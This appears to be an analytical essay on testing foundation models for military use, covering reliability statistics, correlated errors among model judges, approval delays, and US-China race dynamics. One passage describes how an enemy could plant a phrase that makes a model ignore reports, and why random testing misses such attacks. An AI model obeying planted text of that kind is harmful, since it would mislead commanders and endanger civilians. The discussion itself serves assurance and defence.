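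Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Two analysts will overlook different things, but a model that tends to drop dates from a certain kind of report will do so in every file and in every cell that uses it. A second program that ranks targets from the summaries will repeat the omission, which is the build-up of errors that Khlaaf and Myers West warn about. A reviewer can catch the omission only by opening the original file.

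The chance of catching an error in the model's summary before a strike depends on the target. With a fixed building, the officer usually has time to check the file, so the summary could serve as a guide to the documents. With a moving target, the officer may have a few minutes and only the summary to go on, and a strike cannot be undone. The person who accepts the risk should therefore approve the two uses separately and have the power to withdraw the model. That person should not be the officer at the screen, who did not choose the model and may not know its error rate.

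Nobody outside the military can say whether a model would pass, because no such measurements are public. With such measurements, safety engineers would most likely approve a model that helps an analyst on fixed targets and reject one that replaces the analyst under time pressure.

### Does bad old software excuse bad new software?

The comparative-risk reply also applies to software. If much of the software the military already runs never met the critics' standards, it seems unfair to hold back foundation models.

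French guidance on driverless transport, issued by STRMTG, states that a new system can't enter service by being equivalent to an unsatisfactory one. European rules have the same effect because they require the older system to be one that regulators would still approve today. A weapon system whose password testers can guess in nine seconds can't serve as a baseline either.

Regulators do treat old and new equipment differently, though, and with good reason: a safeguard costs much less to include in a new design than to add to something already in use. HSE weighs cost against benefit in both cases, so it accepts that a safeguard it would require in a new plant may not be reasonably practicable to add to an old one. An old system may therefore lawfully stay in service at a level of safety that would keep a new one out.

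Defenders of new software can still reply that people have to use the old system in the meantime, so refusing a better but still deficient replacement leaves everyone worse off. This is Kalra and Groves's argument again, and it is correct if the only options are to keep the old system or replace it. A third option is to repair the old system. The clock error that let a Scud through at Dhahran could be corrected without replacing the air defense system. The United States faced a similar choice about its older nuclear warheads, which Sandia's engineers campaigned for years to repair.

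Repair is sometimes too slow, as with the long-delayed replacement for the target database in the Minab case. It can then be right to use a better but imperfect tool for a limited time, if somebody has measured the improvement and set a date to reconsider. Otherwise the temporary tool may become another piece of old software that nobody has checked.

But a language model is often added on top of the old software, reading from the same database, rather than replacing it. A model that summarized the Minab file would have started from the same false label as everyone else, and could have added errors of its own. The right comparison is then between the database with the model and the database without it. Connecting the database to the tool in which an analyst had recorded the change in 2019 might have been a cheaper and more certain improvement.

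## How much testing would show that a model is safer than a human?

A few hundred old files, as in the targeting-cell example, would show very little about whether the model is safer than the analysts. With 500 files each, the example's invented error rates of 1.5% for the model and 1% for the analysts would give seven or eight omissions about civilians for the model and five for the analysts, a gap that chance could easily produce. The number of cases a test needs depends mainly on how rare the errors are. Thousands of cases are enough to compare errors that people make several times in a hundred, and an army can run a test of that size. Errors that happen once in 10,000 cases require hundreds of thousands of cases, and no practical test is large enough for the rarest and worst failures.

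### A test with no failures

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, so a failure on one doesn't change the chance of a failure on the next. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5% and the model still completes all n trials without failing, evaluators can rule out a failure rate of p or higher with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ≈ 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So n trials without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate.

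It therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure to show that a model fails less than once in 100 cases, and 30,000 to show that it fails less than once in 10,000. One failure during the test raises the 30,000 to about 47,000. Showing less than one failure per billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

Engineers do set targets that strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite the requirement that catastrophic failures in civil aircraft occur no more than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion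 ten-hour missions. Engineers testing ten copies at once would wait about 114,000 years on average to see the first failure.

Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures come to light first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the system less. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time at the 40th failure was 22 times the expected wait for the next failure. At the 130th, it was 70 times the expected wait.

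Ordinary software can't pass such a test either, so critics of foundation models should not make too much of this point. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but includes the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability. The aviation standards that Littlewood and Strigini examined relied on good practice and documentation, and set no numerical limit on software errors because there was no trustworthy way to measure them. But engineers can keep conventional software simple and prove some of its properties, which they can't yet do for a large language model.

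Butler and Finelli allow one exception, a system that people use rarely but can test quickly. A program that handles one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test, could meet their billion-mission standard in 1.3 years. Testing a language model takes longer because, although the model can summarize thousands of files overnight, somebody must also decide whether each summary is right. If an expert needs ten minutes for each one, checking 30,000 summaries takes 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years, and checking three billion takes 250,000 working years.

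### Comparing two error rates

The comparative-risk reply usually needs less than this, because it asks only whether the model errs less often than people do. For two groups of equal size, the standard formula for the number of cases in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true error rates of the people and the model. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that if the two rates are equal, the test will wrongly show a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means that the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size.

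Take error rates of 5% and 4%. The terms in square brackets are 0.0475 and 0.0384, which add up to 0.0859. Dividing by 0.01², or 0.0001, gives 859, and multiplying by 2.8², about 7.85, gives roughly 6,700. Evaluators would need 6,700 cases for the analysts and 6,700 for the model. The same formula gives these results for other comparisons:

| Rates to tell apart | Cases in each group |
|---|---|
| 48% and 97% of plans viable, as in DASH 3 | About 10 |
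| Errors in 4% and 2% of cases | 1,100 |
| Errors in 5% and 4% of cases | 6,700 |
| Errors in 1.5% and 1% of cases | 7,700 |
| Errors in 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 cases | 470,000 |

The formula is only rough for very small groups, but it shows that a modest test is enough if a vendor's model is far better than the staff at a common task. The last row requires a much larger test because errors are so rare. Evaluators would expect only 47 errors in 470,000 human decisions, and about 24 in the same number of decisions by a model that is twice as safe.

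Testing the analysts and the model on the same files can reduce the number of files needed. If the analysts err on 5% of files, the model errs on 4%, and both err on the same 2%, about 3,900 files are enough, because only files that one side gets right and the other gets wrong help show which side errs less often.

Showing that a model is no worse than a human requires a different test from showing that it is safer. A vendor who finds no significant difference in 50 cases has not shown that the model is no worse, because 50 cases are too few to tell. Evaluators first have to say how much worse would still be acceptable, for example one percentage point. If the model and the human both err 5% of the time, ruling out a larger gap than that takes about 5,900 cases each, at the same power and a one-sided 5% level.

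People's rarest errors are also hard to measure, which helps the defenders of AI. If analysts cause a disaster once in 10,000 cases, a critic would need the same hundreds of thousands of cases to show that the analysts are safer than the model. When errors are that rare, the argument for using analysts or the model has to rest on how the whole process works, including whether anyone can catch or undo a mistake.

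### Do different models make different mistakes?

If two reviewers each miss 5% of errors, independently, together they miss only 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). A model that misses 3% is better than either reviewer alone, but two copies of it that miss the same errors still miss 3% together, 12 times as much as the two people. The people lose most of that advantage if one sees the other's answer first. They can avoid this by working separately, which doesn't help two identical models.

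Checkers built on models from different companies can still make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on picking the better of two answers. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no connection and 1 means identical errors. If two checkers each miss a share p, and their errors have correlation ρ, they jointly miss p² + ρp(1 − p). At a correlation of 0.56, two models that each miss 3% would jointly miss about 1.7%, compared with the 0.09% expected if their errors were independent.

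This problem may get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

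Agreement among many models can therefore give false confidence. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and together provided about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, far below the near certainty that nine independent votes would give. Human annotators also shared errors, but much less, with a score equivalent to 5.8 independent votes.

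*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a higher figure for forecasting, a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. This figure needs more caution because the paper measures an error as the forecast minus the outcome. On this measure, two forecasters who answer 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because the outcomes alone would determine the errors of both.

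Redundancy still helps in some settings. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people wrote programs to the same specification for a missile-launch decision, and the programs often failed on the same inputs. In the new experiment, AI agents wrote 48 versions. In a million random tests, at least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Even so, a majority vote among three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131, and about two-thirds of the possible trios had no failures in the tests.

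Voting helped less in other studies. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that, on 224 programming problems, voting brought less than half the gain it would have if failures were independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%.

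So a second model is often worth having, but to measure its value, evaluators have to run both models on the same cases and count the errors they share, rather than multiply their error rates. Hossain and colleagues also found that the strongest models shared few errors with weaker open ones. Mixing the two kinds made the votes more independent, though on one test the mixture was slightly less accurate than the three strong models alone.

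### More decisions, more errors

A model that makes errors less often than humans can still cause more harm if people use it to make more decisions. A staff that makes 100 decisions with a 4% error rate makes four errors. If a model lowers the error rate to 2% but raises the number of decisions to 1,000, the number of errors rises to 20.

One could reply that the faster process also produces 980 correct decisions instead of 96. Let v be the value of a correct decision and c the harm from a wrong one. The net value is 96v − 4c for the staff alone and 980v − 20c for the faster process, so the faster process is better as long as a wrong decision does less than about 55 times as much harm as a correct one does good. An error in sorting routine messages almost certainly does less harm than that. In targeting, an error that kills children may well do more, and many people would refuse to make the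 comparison at all. This calculation also gives every correct decision the same value, although commanders presumably deal with the most important targets first.

Speed and accuracy are also separate choices. The same model, held to 100 decisions, would make two errors.

At 5,000 targets a day, the figure Katrina Manson gave for Maven, 30,000 test cases would accumulate in six days. But they count as trials only if somebody finds out whether each answer was right, and errors can go uncorrected for years, as the false label on the Minab school did.

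### Tests that resemble real use

All these formulas assume that the test cases are a fair sample of the cases the model will be used on. Littlewood and Strigini say that any prediction requires this, and that engineers had no method for using a reliability figure from one environment to predict reliability in another.

Suppose a model makes errors on 1% of ordinary files and 20% of messy ones, meaning files with bad translations or missing dates. If 5% of the test files are messy, its overall error rate is about 2%. If war makes half the files messy, the rate rises to 10.5%, though the model has not changed. Evaluators can account for this by testing each kind of file separately and reporting the worst result along with the average.

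Repetition can also make a test look bigger than it is. Running 300 files 100 times each produces 30,000 results, but if the failures depend on the file, the test has only about 300 independent trials and supports an upper limit of 1 in 100 on the failure rate.

The records also need enough detail to distinguish types of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines logs that record when a safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or stepped in without need. Such logs can lead even an assessor who tries to be cautious to dangerously optimistic conclusions. A military log should likewise separate summaries that leave out a fact from summaries that invent one.

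The estimates are also unreliable against an enemy, who does not choose inputs at random. Suppose one phrase makes a model ignore a report, and the phrase appears by chance in one file in a million. A random test of 30,000 files has about a 3% chance of including it. An enemy who discovers the phrase can put it in every message, which raises the failure rate on those messages from one in a million to 100%. Even an unreliable trick is useful to an enemy who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success.

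Random trials, however many, cannot measure the risk that an adversary will deceive the model. Evaluators need skilled attackers to search for failures, and if the attackers find none, the strength of that evidence depends on their skill, time and access to the model. Human analysts can be deceived too, so a fair comparison would have the same attackers try to deceive both.

### When a new version arrives

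AI companies often replace their models. The more confident testers can be that a new version is no worse than the old one, the more the old version's test results still count.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how many test miles self-driving cars would need. In their example, the first version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. Together with strong evidence about its design, that is enough to show that it is as safe as human drivers. If assessors are certain that the second version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% confident, it needs 19 million. If they are 80% confident, it needs 170 million, more than the first version did. The method assumes the worst about the remaining doubt, and the strong evidence about the first design does not carry over to the second.

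Retraining can change a language model's behavior on many tasks at once, so it is hard to see how anyone could be 99% confident about a retrained model before testing it. Even a small repair can introduce a new fault, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, and only a long run without failures restores full confidence.

Much of the work can be reused. The slowest part of the targeting-cell test is getting experts to agree on the decisive facts in each file, and later versions of the model can be scored against the same list in far less time. Reuse depends on keeping the files secret from the developers, who might otherwise tune the model to them. Without a reusable test, the Pentagon's 30-day target leaves little time to learn about rare errors.

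### How to manage with fewer trials

The simplest way to reduce the testing needed is to narrow the model's use. A model that only sorts maintenance reports receives fewer kinds of input, so a representative sample is easier to collect. Its mistakes also do less damage, so the threshold might be 1 error in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, which reduces the number of error-free trials needed from 30,000 to 300. Littlewood and Strigini accept part of the comparative-risk reply. They write that even a moderately dependable machine can lower the risk where people are known to make many mistakes, and they give robotic surgery as an example.

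An independent check can also reduce the amount of testing needed. British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s put the failure rate of safety-critical software at no less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants that needed greater reliability had to have separate safeguards. If a model and a separate check fail independently, a few hundred trials of each without a failure are enough to support a combined failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000.

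It is hard to show that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, engineers could test for 100 years and probably never see it. Engineers therefore have to argue for independence mainly from the design, as they did for Sandia's weapons.

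A very simple check is the most convincing kind because it might contain no relevant fault. Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, examines systems in which one of two parts is probably perfect. For example, a short program could block any target whose newest image is more than a month old. If the model overlooks old images once in 100 cases, and engineers are 95% sure that the program has no faults, a simple estimate of the combined failure rate is 1/100 × 1/20, or 1 in 2,000. This estimate assumes that any fault in the program is unrelated to the model's errors. The program also works only if the date in the database is correct.

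Conservative Bayesian methods let assessors use what they knew before the test. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, and the method makes the most pessimistic assumption consistent with them. Suppose they are 90% confident that a model fails no more than once in a million cases, and want to be 95% confident that it fails no more than once in 10,000. Their odds must rise from 9:1 to 19:1. Under the formula from Zhao and colleagues, the number of trials they need without a failure is ln(19/9) divided by the difference between the two failure rates, or about 7,500 instead of 30,000. If they start only 10% confident, they need about 52,000.

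Prior evidence can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed, but only if the evidence is good. Zhao and colleagues were thinking of cars with a simple backup system that engineers could verify. A vendor's enthusiasm or a high score on general benchmarks would not justify 90% confidence in a language model's performance on targeting files.

The last method is to extend use in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe a scheme called confidence bootstrapping, in which operators limit early use, and safe experience then justifies wider use. A formula from Littlewood and Strigini shows how cautious the steps must be. If all an observer knows about a system is that it has run for t hours without failure, it has only a 50% chance of lasting another t hours. Roughly the same rule applies to cases, so after 3,000 clean cases, the next 300 carry about a 9% chance of at least one failure, and the chance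 of reaching 30,000 without one is only 10%. Operators who start with no other evidence should therefore expect a failure at some stage, and they need to check the early stages closely enough to catch it before anyone acts on it.

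## Would slower adoption give ground to China?

Testing in careful stages takes months, and the competitive-necessity reply is that the United States can't spare them. Whether that is true depends on how far behind China is and whether testing is what holds American forces back.

### How close are Chinese models?

Most measurements in 2026 put the best Chinese models some months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research organization that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that every model at the top of its index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, in April and judged it to be about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026).

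After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated the gap as closed. On Arena, which ranks models by votes from people who compare their answers, Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website or app that users see). In Arena's general text ranking, it also ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40% less than Opus.

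Government testers got less dramatic results on tasks closer to military work. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was well below the newest leading models at cyber tasks such as writing programs that exploit security flaws. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, lagged behind the leading American models, although it was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run themselves) at its release.

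Later figures disagree even more. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3%, the smallest on record. In December Qi Ruifeng's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026) reported scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked 12th with a score of 47, 28% below Claude Fable 5.2's 65.

China appeared to fall so far behind in two months partly because Artificial Analysis had made its index harder in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world on the old version. Qi, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, thinks the new tests reveal a difference that the old ones hid. He is probably right, because a test can't distinguish between the best models if they all do well on it.

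China is therefore close behind, and has been ahead on a few tasks, but the United States still leads on most measures. Some of China's speed has come from distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Qi writes that US companies are now trying to stop this. If they succeed, they may protect more of the lead than skipping a few months of military tests would.

Protecting American models has limits, though, because Chinese forces can run any open-weight model, whoever made it. Epoch AI calculates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by only about four months since January 2026.

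### From a good model to a military that uses it

A lead in models becomes a military lead only when forces use the models. Suppose American models are L months ahead, and the American military takes A months to put a new model into use while the Chinese military takes C months. The American lead in the field is then L + C − A. If L is seven months and both militaries take six months, the lead in the field is seven months. If the Chinese military needed only one month, the lead would be two months.

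Each month the United States spends on testing therefore shortens its lead by a month, which is a premise of the competitive-necessity reply. But the remaining lead depends heavily on C, and no public source gives a good estimate of C.

Chinese forces are clearly interested in foundation models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen tenders from Chinese military bodies that year had mentioned DeepSeek. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a self-driving military vehicle that used DeepSeek's models. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Like most of the Pentagon's figures, this one measures speed but not errors. The tenders show what the military wants to buy, which may be very different from what its units can use.

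Chinese military experts have worried about many of the same problems as American safety engineers. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The writers complained of poor military data, weak networks, inadequate testing and AI that commanders could not trust, and many thought China was behind the United States. Most of the articles predate ChatGPT, so they can't show how Chinese forces handle language models now. Recorded Future, a security company, found in *Artificial Eyes* (2025) that the Chinese military had quickly adopted generative AI for intelligence work, and that some of its specialists were still warning about the risks.

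This evidence weakens Horacio Rozanski's claim that China is simply "more reckless", but doesn't refute it. Experts who publish warnings may have little influence on commanders, and some may exaggerate a problem to win funding for their research. China could also overrule its doubters by order, as Pete Hegseth has tried to do in the Pentagon.

In the January memo, the Department of War says the United States already leads its adversaries in integrating AI into its military and has two decades of combat data "that no other military can replicate". China has not fought a major war since 1979. If the memo is right, a short delay would shrink the American lead rather than give China one. Officials can reply that the United States shouldn't waste such a valuable lead on paperwork.

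### What slows adoption in the Pentagon?

The officials' best evidence concerns the authority to operate, or ATO, a formal permission to run software on a military network. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) reports that the Army, Navy and Air Force all routinely take three to six months or longer to grant one. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, thinks this process makes Hegseth's 30-day target for new models unreachable.

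Much of that time goes to repeating assessments. The Army requires a separate assessment for each setting, so permission to use a program on a headquarters network doesn't cover a disconnected device in the field. One service's test results also don't formally count in another's assessment. If the Air Force certifies a program that predicts faults in aircraft engines, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy's testers start again and don't have to read the Air Force's evidence.

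The Defense Innovation Board's *Lowering Barriers to Innovation* made a similar complaint in 2024. The board, which advises the secretary of defense, said that officials force companies through repeated authorizations and that the department has too few approved cloud systems for running new software. It recommended that approval in one place count elsewhere, and that updates to an approved product not need a new authorization to operate (ATO).

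The delay is especially harmful for foundation models, because a vendor may replace a model before the military has permission to use it. Hegseth wrote in his memo that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". If American models are seven months ahead and permission takes six months, American forces would be using models only about a month ahead of the newest Chinese ones. Losing that much of the lead is a strong reason to end repeated approvals.

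It is a much weaker reason to test less. An ATO mainly concerns security, and even a perfect security review would reveal little about how often a model leaves civilians out of a summary. Courtney also warns that a model could pass its performance tests and still be easy for an enemy to fool. The Pentagon could share one service's security evidence with the others and use some of the time saved to measure errors.

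### Do tests delay programs, or do faults?

Around 2010, managers of weapons programs complained that Pentagon testers added requirements, costs and delays. The Pentagon investigated. According to *DoD testers not to blame for delays* (2011), a team led by retired Rear Admiral Kathleen Paige found no significant evidence that testers typically did so. A related review of 40 programs with significant delays found that faults discovered in testing had contributed in 37 of them.

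The Pentagon's head of operational testing, J. Michael Gilmore, published a larger count in December 2011. Gilmore, in *Key Issues Causing Program Delays in Defense Acquisition*, examined 67 programs that had fallen behind schedule or gone far over budget. His office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), extended the study to 115 delayed programs in DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014). The main results were:

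| | 2011 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs examined | 67 | 115 |
| Tests found performance problems | 56 (84%) | 87 (76%) |
| Running the tests caused problems | 8 (12%) | 26 (23%) |
| Running the tests was the only cause of delay | 1 | 0 |

Most programs had several causes of delay. In the 2014 study, 72 had trouble with funding, scheduling or management, and 61 had trouble with manufacturing, software development or integration. In 2011, testing alone delayed only one program, an Army command system whose test unit had gone on deployment. Operational testing was also cheap, averaging 0.65% of total program cost across 78 programs.

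Testers have an interest in this conclusion, but Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, co-signed the June 2011 memo that reported the first results, and Paige's separate inquiry agreed with it. A greater weakness is that Gilmore measured delay against a program's latest published schedule. If the schedule set aside a year for tests and the tests took a year, he counted no delay. His figures show that tests rarely make a program late, but not whether the planned tests were the right length.

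The newer figures also support the critics of testing slightly more. Problems with running tests appeared in 23% of the programs in 2014, though DOT&E still called them the least common reason for delay. The Navy had such problems in 16 of its 43 programs, often because ships or targets were not available. The remedy for those shortages was more test ships and targets rather than weaker tests.

Late approval did not always keep equipment from troops. The PAC-3, an advanced version of the Patriot missile, failed to meet all its key requirements in a 2002 test, and its approval for full-rate production slipped by at least 15 years. The Army kept buying the missiles in batches, and Patriot units still went to war in Iraq in 2003. The Reaper drone was approved for full production more than seven years late, but the delay did not affect deliveries.

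None of these programs was a language model. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) is more useful on how well the old methods suit new software, and it partly supports the officials' view. The board called testing essential and credited it with producing systems that forces can use with confidence. But the Pentagon ties most testing to long purchasing programs, so years may pass between setting a system's requirements and its final test in realistic conditions. By then the enemy may have changed, and the requirements may be out of date. The board wanted testing to start earlier and continue through training and operations, as it does for many commercial products. This is faster than one long examination at the end but requires more people and equipment.

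Many other things slow adoption. The Defense Innovation Board sorted its 13 barriers under seven headings, including leadership, security clearances, secure buildings, contracts and software licenses. Testing whether a system works was not one of the headings. In the speech that Lopez covered, Hegseth also said that too much of the military's data was "stranded" in separate programs where engineers could not use it. Courtney adds that the services label their data differently, and that older contracts may stop one service from sharing a model with another.

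The Pentagon has since tried to speed up adoption. Besides creating the board that can waive requirements, Hegseth's memo set a July 2026 deadline for seven priority AI projects to demonstrate results. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed the deadline and had not reported on the projects' status. They support removing old barriers but argue that the Pentagon also needs staff, infrastructure and policies for evaluating models. In May the Pentagon raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate their products.

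The missed deadline is evidence against the idea that adoption would be fast if the department could waive its rules. It doesn't prove that a lack of evaluators caused the delay, since the projects may have had trouble with data, contracts or the technology itself. The available evidence suggests that repeated approvals meaningfully delay US adoption, while performance tests mostly reveal problems that somebody would have had to deal with anyway.

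### Does cutting safety help a country win a race?

Even if assurance takes time, skipping it may not be worth the risk. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known model of this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so more safety slows a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

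A team gets 1 point if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures hostility. At e = 1 a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it doesn't care who wins.

Take two teams that know each other's skill, with team A ahead of team B by an amount Δ. If A chooses safety s, B can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. B's expected score from overtaking is then just under s − Δ, while its expected score from letting A win is (1 − e)s. Overtaking is better for B if:

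s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e

The highest safety level that A can choose without tempting B to overtake is therefore Δ/e, or complete safety if the lead is at least as large as e. If A chooses that level, the chance of disaster is:

| A's lead (Δ) | Hostility 1 | Hostility 0.5 | Hostility 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

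In the model, Team B would take terrible risks to win, and Team A has to take almost as many to stay ahead, even though nobody is stupid or careless. This is the strongest theoretical support for the competitive-necessity reply, because it shows that a team that insists on full safety may lose to a less careful one, and the disaster may happen anyway.

The same table shows that the leader can take more safety precautions when its lead is larger, and Emil Michael's case for patience in peacetime relies on this. Hostility matters as much as the lead. If officials persuade themselves that a Chinese victory would be as bad as a disaster, they will accept risks they would otherwise refuse.

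Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that knowing more about rivals can make a race more dangerous. Suppose two teams have hostility 1 and skill levels drawn at random between 0 and 1. If neither knows any skill level, even its own, each does best by choosing a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If they know both levels, the average chance rises to 67%, because teams that learn they are close in skill cut safety sharply.

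Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager revised this result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). In their model, a small lead may improve a team's chance of winning without guaranteeing victory. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more decisive. Rivals race harder if they learn that they are close, but can relax if they learn that they are far apart. The paper found that public knowledge of everyone's capabilities adds to the danger only if the race is decisive enough.

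False information can do harm in any of these races. If American leaders wrongly believe that China has caught up, they may give up safety to defend a lead that isn't under threat. Fears of a "missile gap" in the late 1950s similarly exaggerated the Soviet Union's strength. A headline about China erasing the American lead, or a benchmark that doesn't distinguish between good models, may have a similar effect.

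### Which assumptions fit military AI?

Military adoption of language models mostly doesn't fit the race model's assumption of a single finish line, after which the winner has everything. If China starts using a language model for supply forms three months before the United States, the United States can catch up in the fourth month, and the delay will have few permanent effects. The assumption fits better if AI gives one side a sudden advantage it can use at once, such as a way to break into the other side's command networks just before a war.

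The assumption that a failure ruins everyone equally fits even less well. When an unreliable targeting system fires on its own side's aircraft, the enemy benefits. Suppose hostility is still 1 and A's lead is still 0.2, but a failure counts as a win for the other team. B's expected score is now just under s − 0.2 if it overtakes, and 1 − s if it waits for A's system to fail. B does better by overtaking only if s is above 0.6, so A can choose a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.2. This lowers the chance that A's system fails from 80% to 40%.

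In that version of the race, reliability is part of what makes a weapon strong. Khlaaf and Myers West make this argument about the whole policy of fast adoption. They hold that lower safety and security thresholds may themselves put the United States at a disadvantage against China, because adversaries could exploit flaws in the models and the models' mistakes could lead commanders into strategic errors. They don't estimate how likely this is, but their argument applies directly to any model that an enemy can feed with text, such as one that summarizes intercepted messages.

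Reliability also affects whether people use a tool. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has documented, and then work around it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of staff would use an untested model from the first day, while 80% would use a tested one that arrives three months later. If each month of use is equally valuable, the tested model catches up in total use by the end of the sixth month, then pulls ahead.

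This example is weaker if war begins in the second month, when only the military with the untested model has one to use. It is also weaker if a new model replaces the old one every six months, because the tested model never gets ahead. The department would then have to reuse its test files on each new version, which again requires evaluators. Automation bias is a further danger. Staff who trust an untested model too much will keep using it, so its faults won't show up as low use.

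A state's self-interest gives commanders a good reason to test whether a model endangers their own troops or lets an enemy deceive them, but a weaker reason to test whether it endangers foreign civilians. The strike on the Minab school killed many children and probably did the United States little military harm. Assurance for civilians therefore can't rest on military advantage alone, and the law of war requires precautions whether or not they bring such an advantage.

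### When is the competitive-necessity reply strong?

A test is worth the delay if the chance that it finds a serious fault, multiplied by the harm that finding the fault would prevent, is greater than the harm from waiting. The "China will not wait" reply is about the harm from waiting. Officials who use it usually treat the other two quantities as small without measuring either.

The delay studies give a rough idea of p for conventional weapons. In 2014, DOT&E oversaw 320 programs, and in at least 87 of them (27%), tests found faults that contributed to a delay of six months or more. If p is 27%, a test is worthwhile whenever the harm it could prevent is more than about four times the harm from waiting. p could be higher or lower for a language model, but there is no obvious reason to assume that general-purpose software in a new and dangerous job would have fewer serious faults than a radio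 or a truck.

The reply is strongest where D is large and p is small. For D to be large, China must have, or be about to get, an advantage in an actual use where a few months could decide something important. A Chinese model's high score on a coding benchmark is not enough. For p to be small, the remaining tests must be unlikely to find anything new, usually because somebody has already run them.

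Defense against cyberattack can meet all these conditions. Suppose Chinese forces are using AI to find flaws in American military networks, and the Air Force has tested a model that finds and repairs such flaws. The Navy wants to use the same version on similar machines but has to wait six months for its own approval. Each week of delay leaves flaws open to attack, the Air Force's evidence already covers most of what the Navy would learn from its own review, and engineers can usually undo a bad repair. The Navy should start using the model on a few systems at once, while it checks how its machines differ from the Air Force's.

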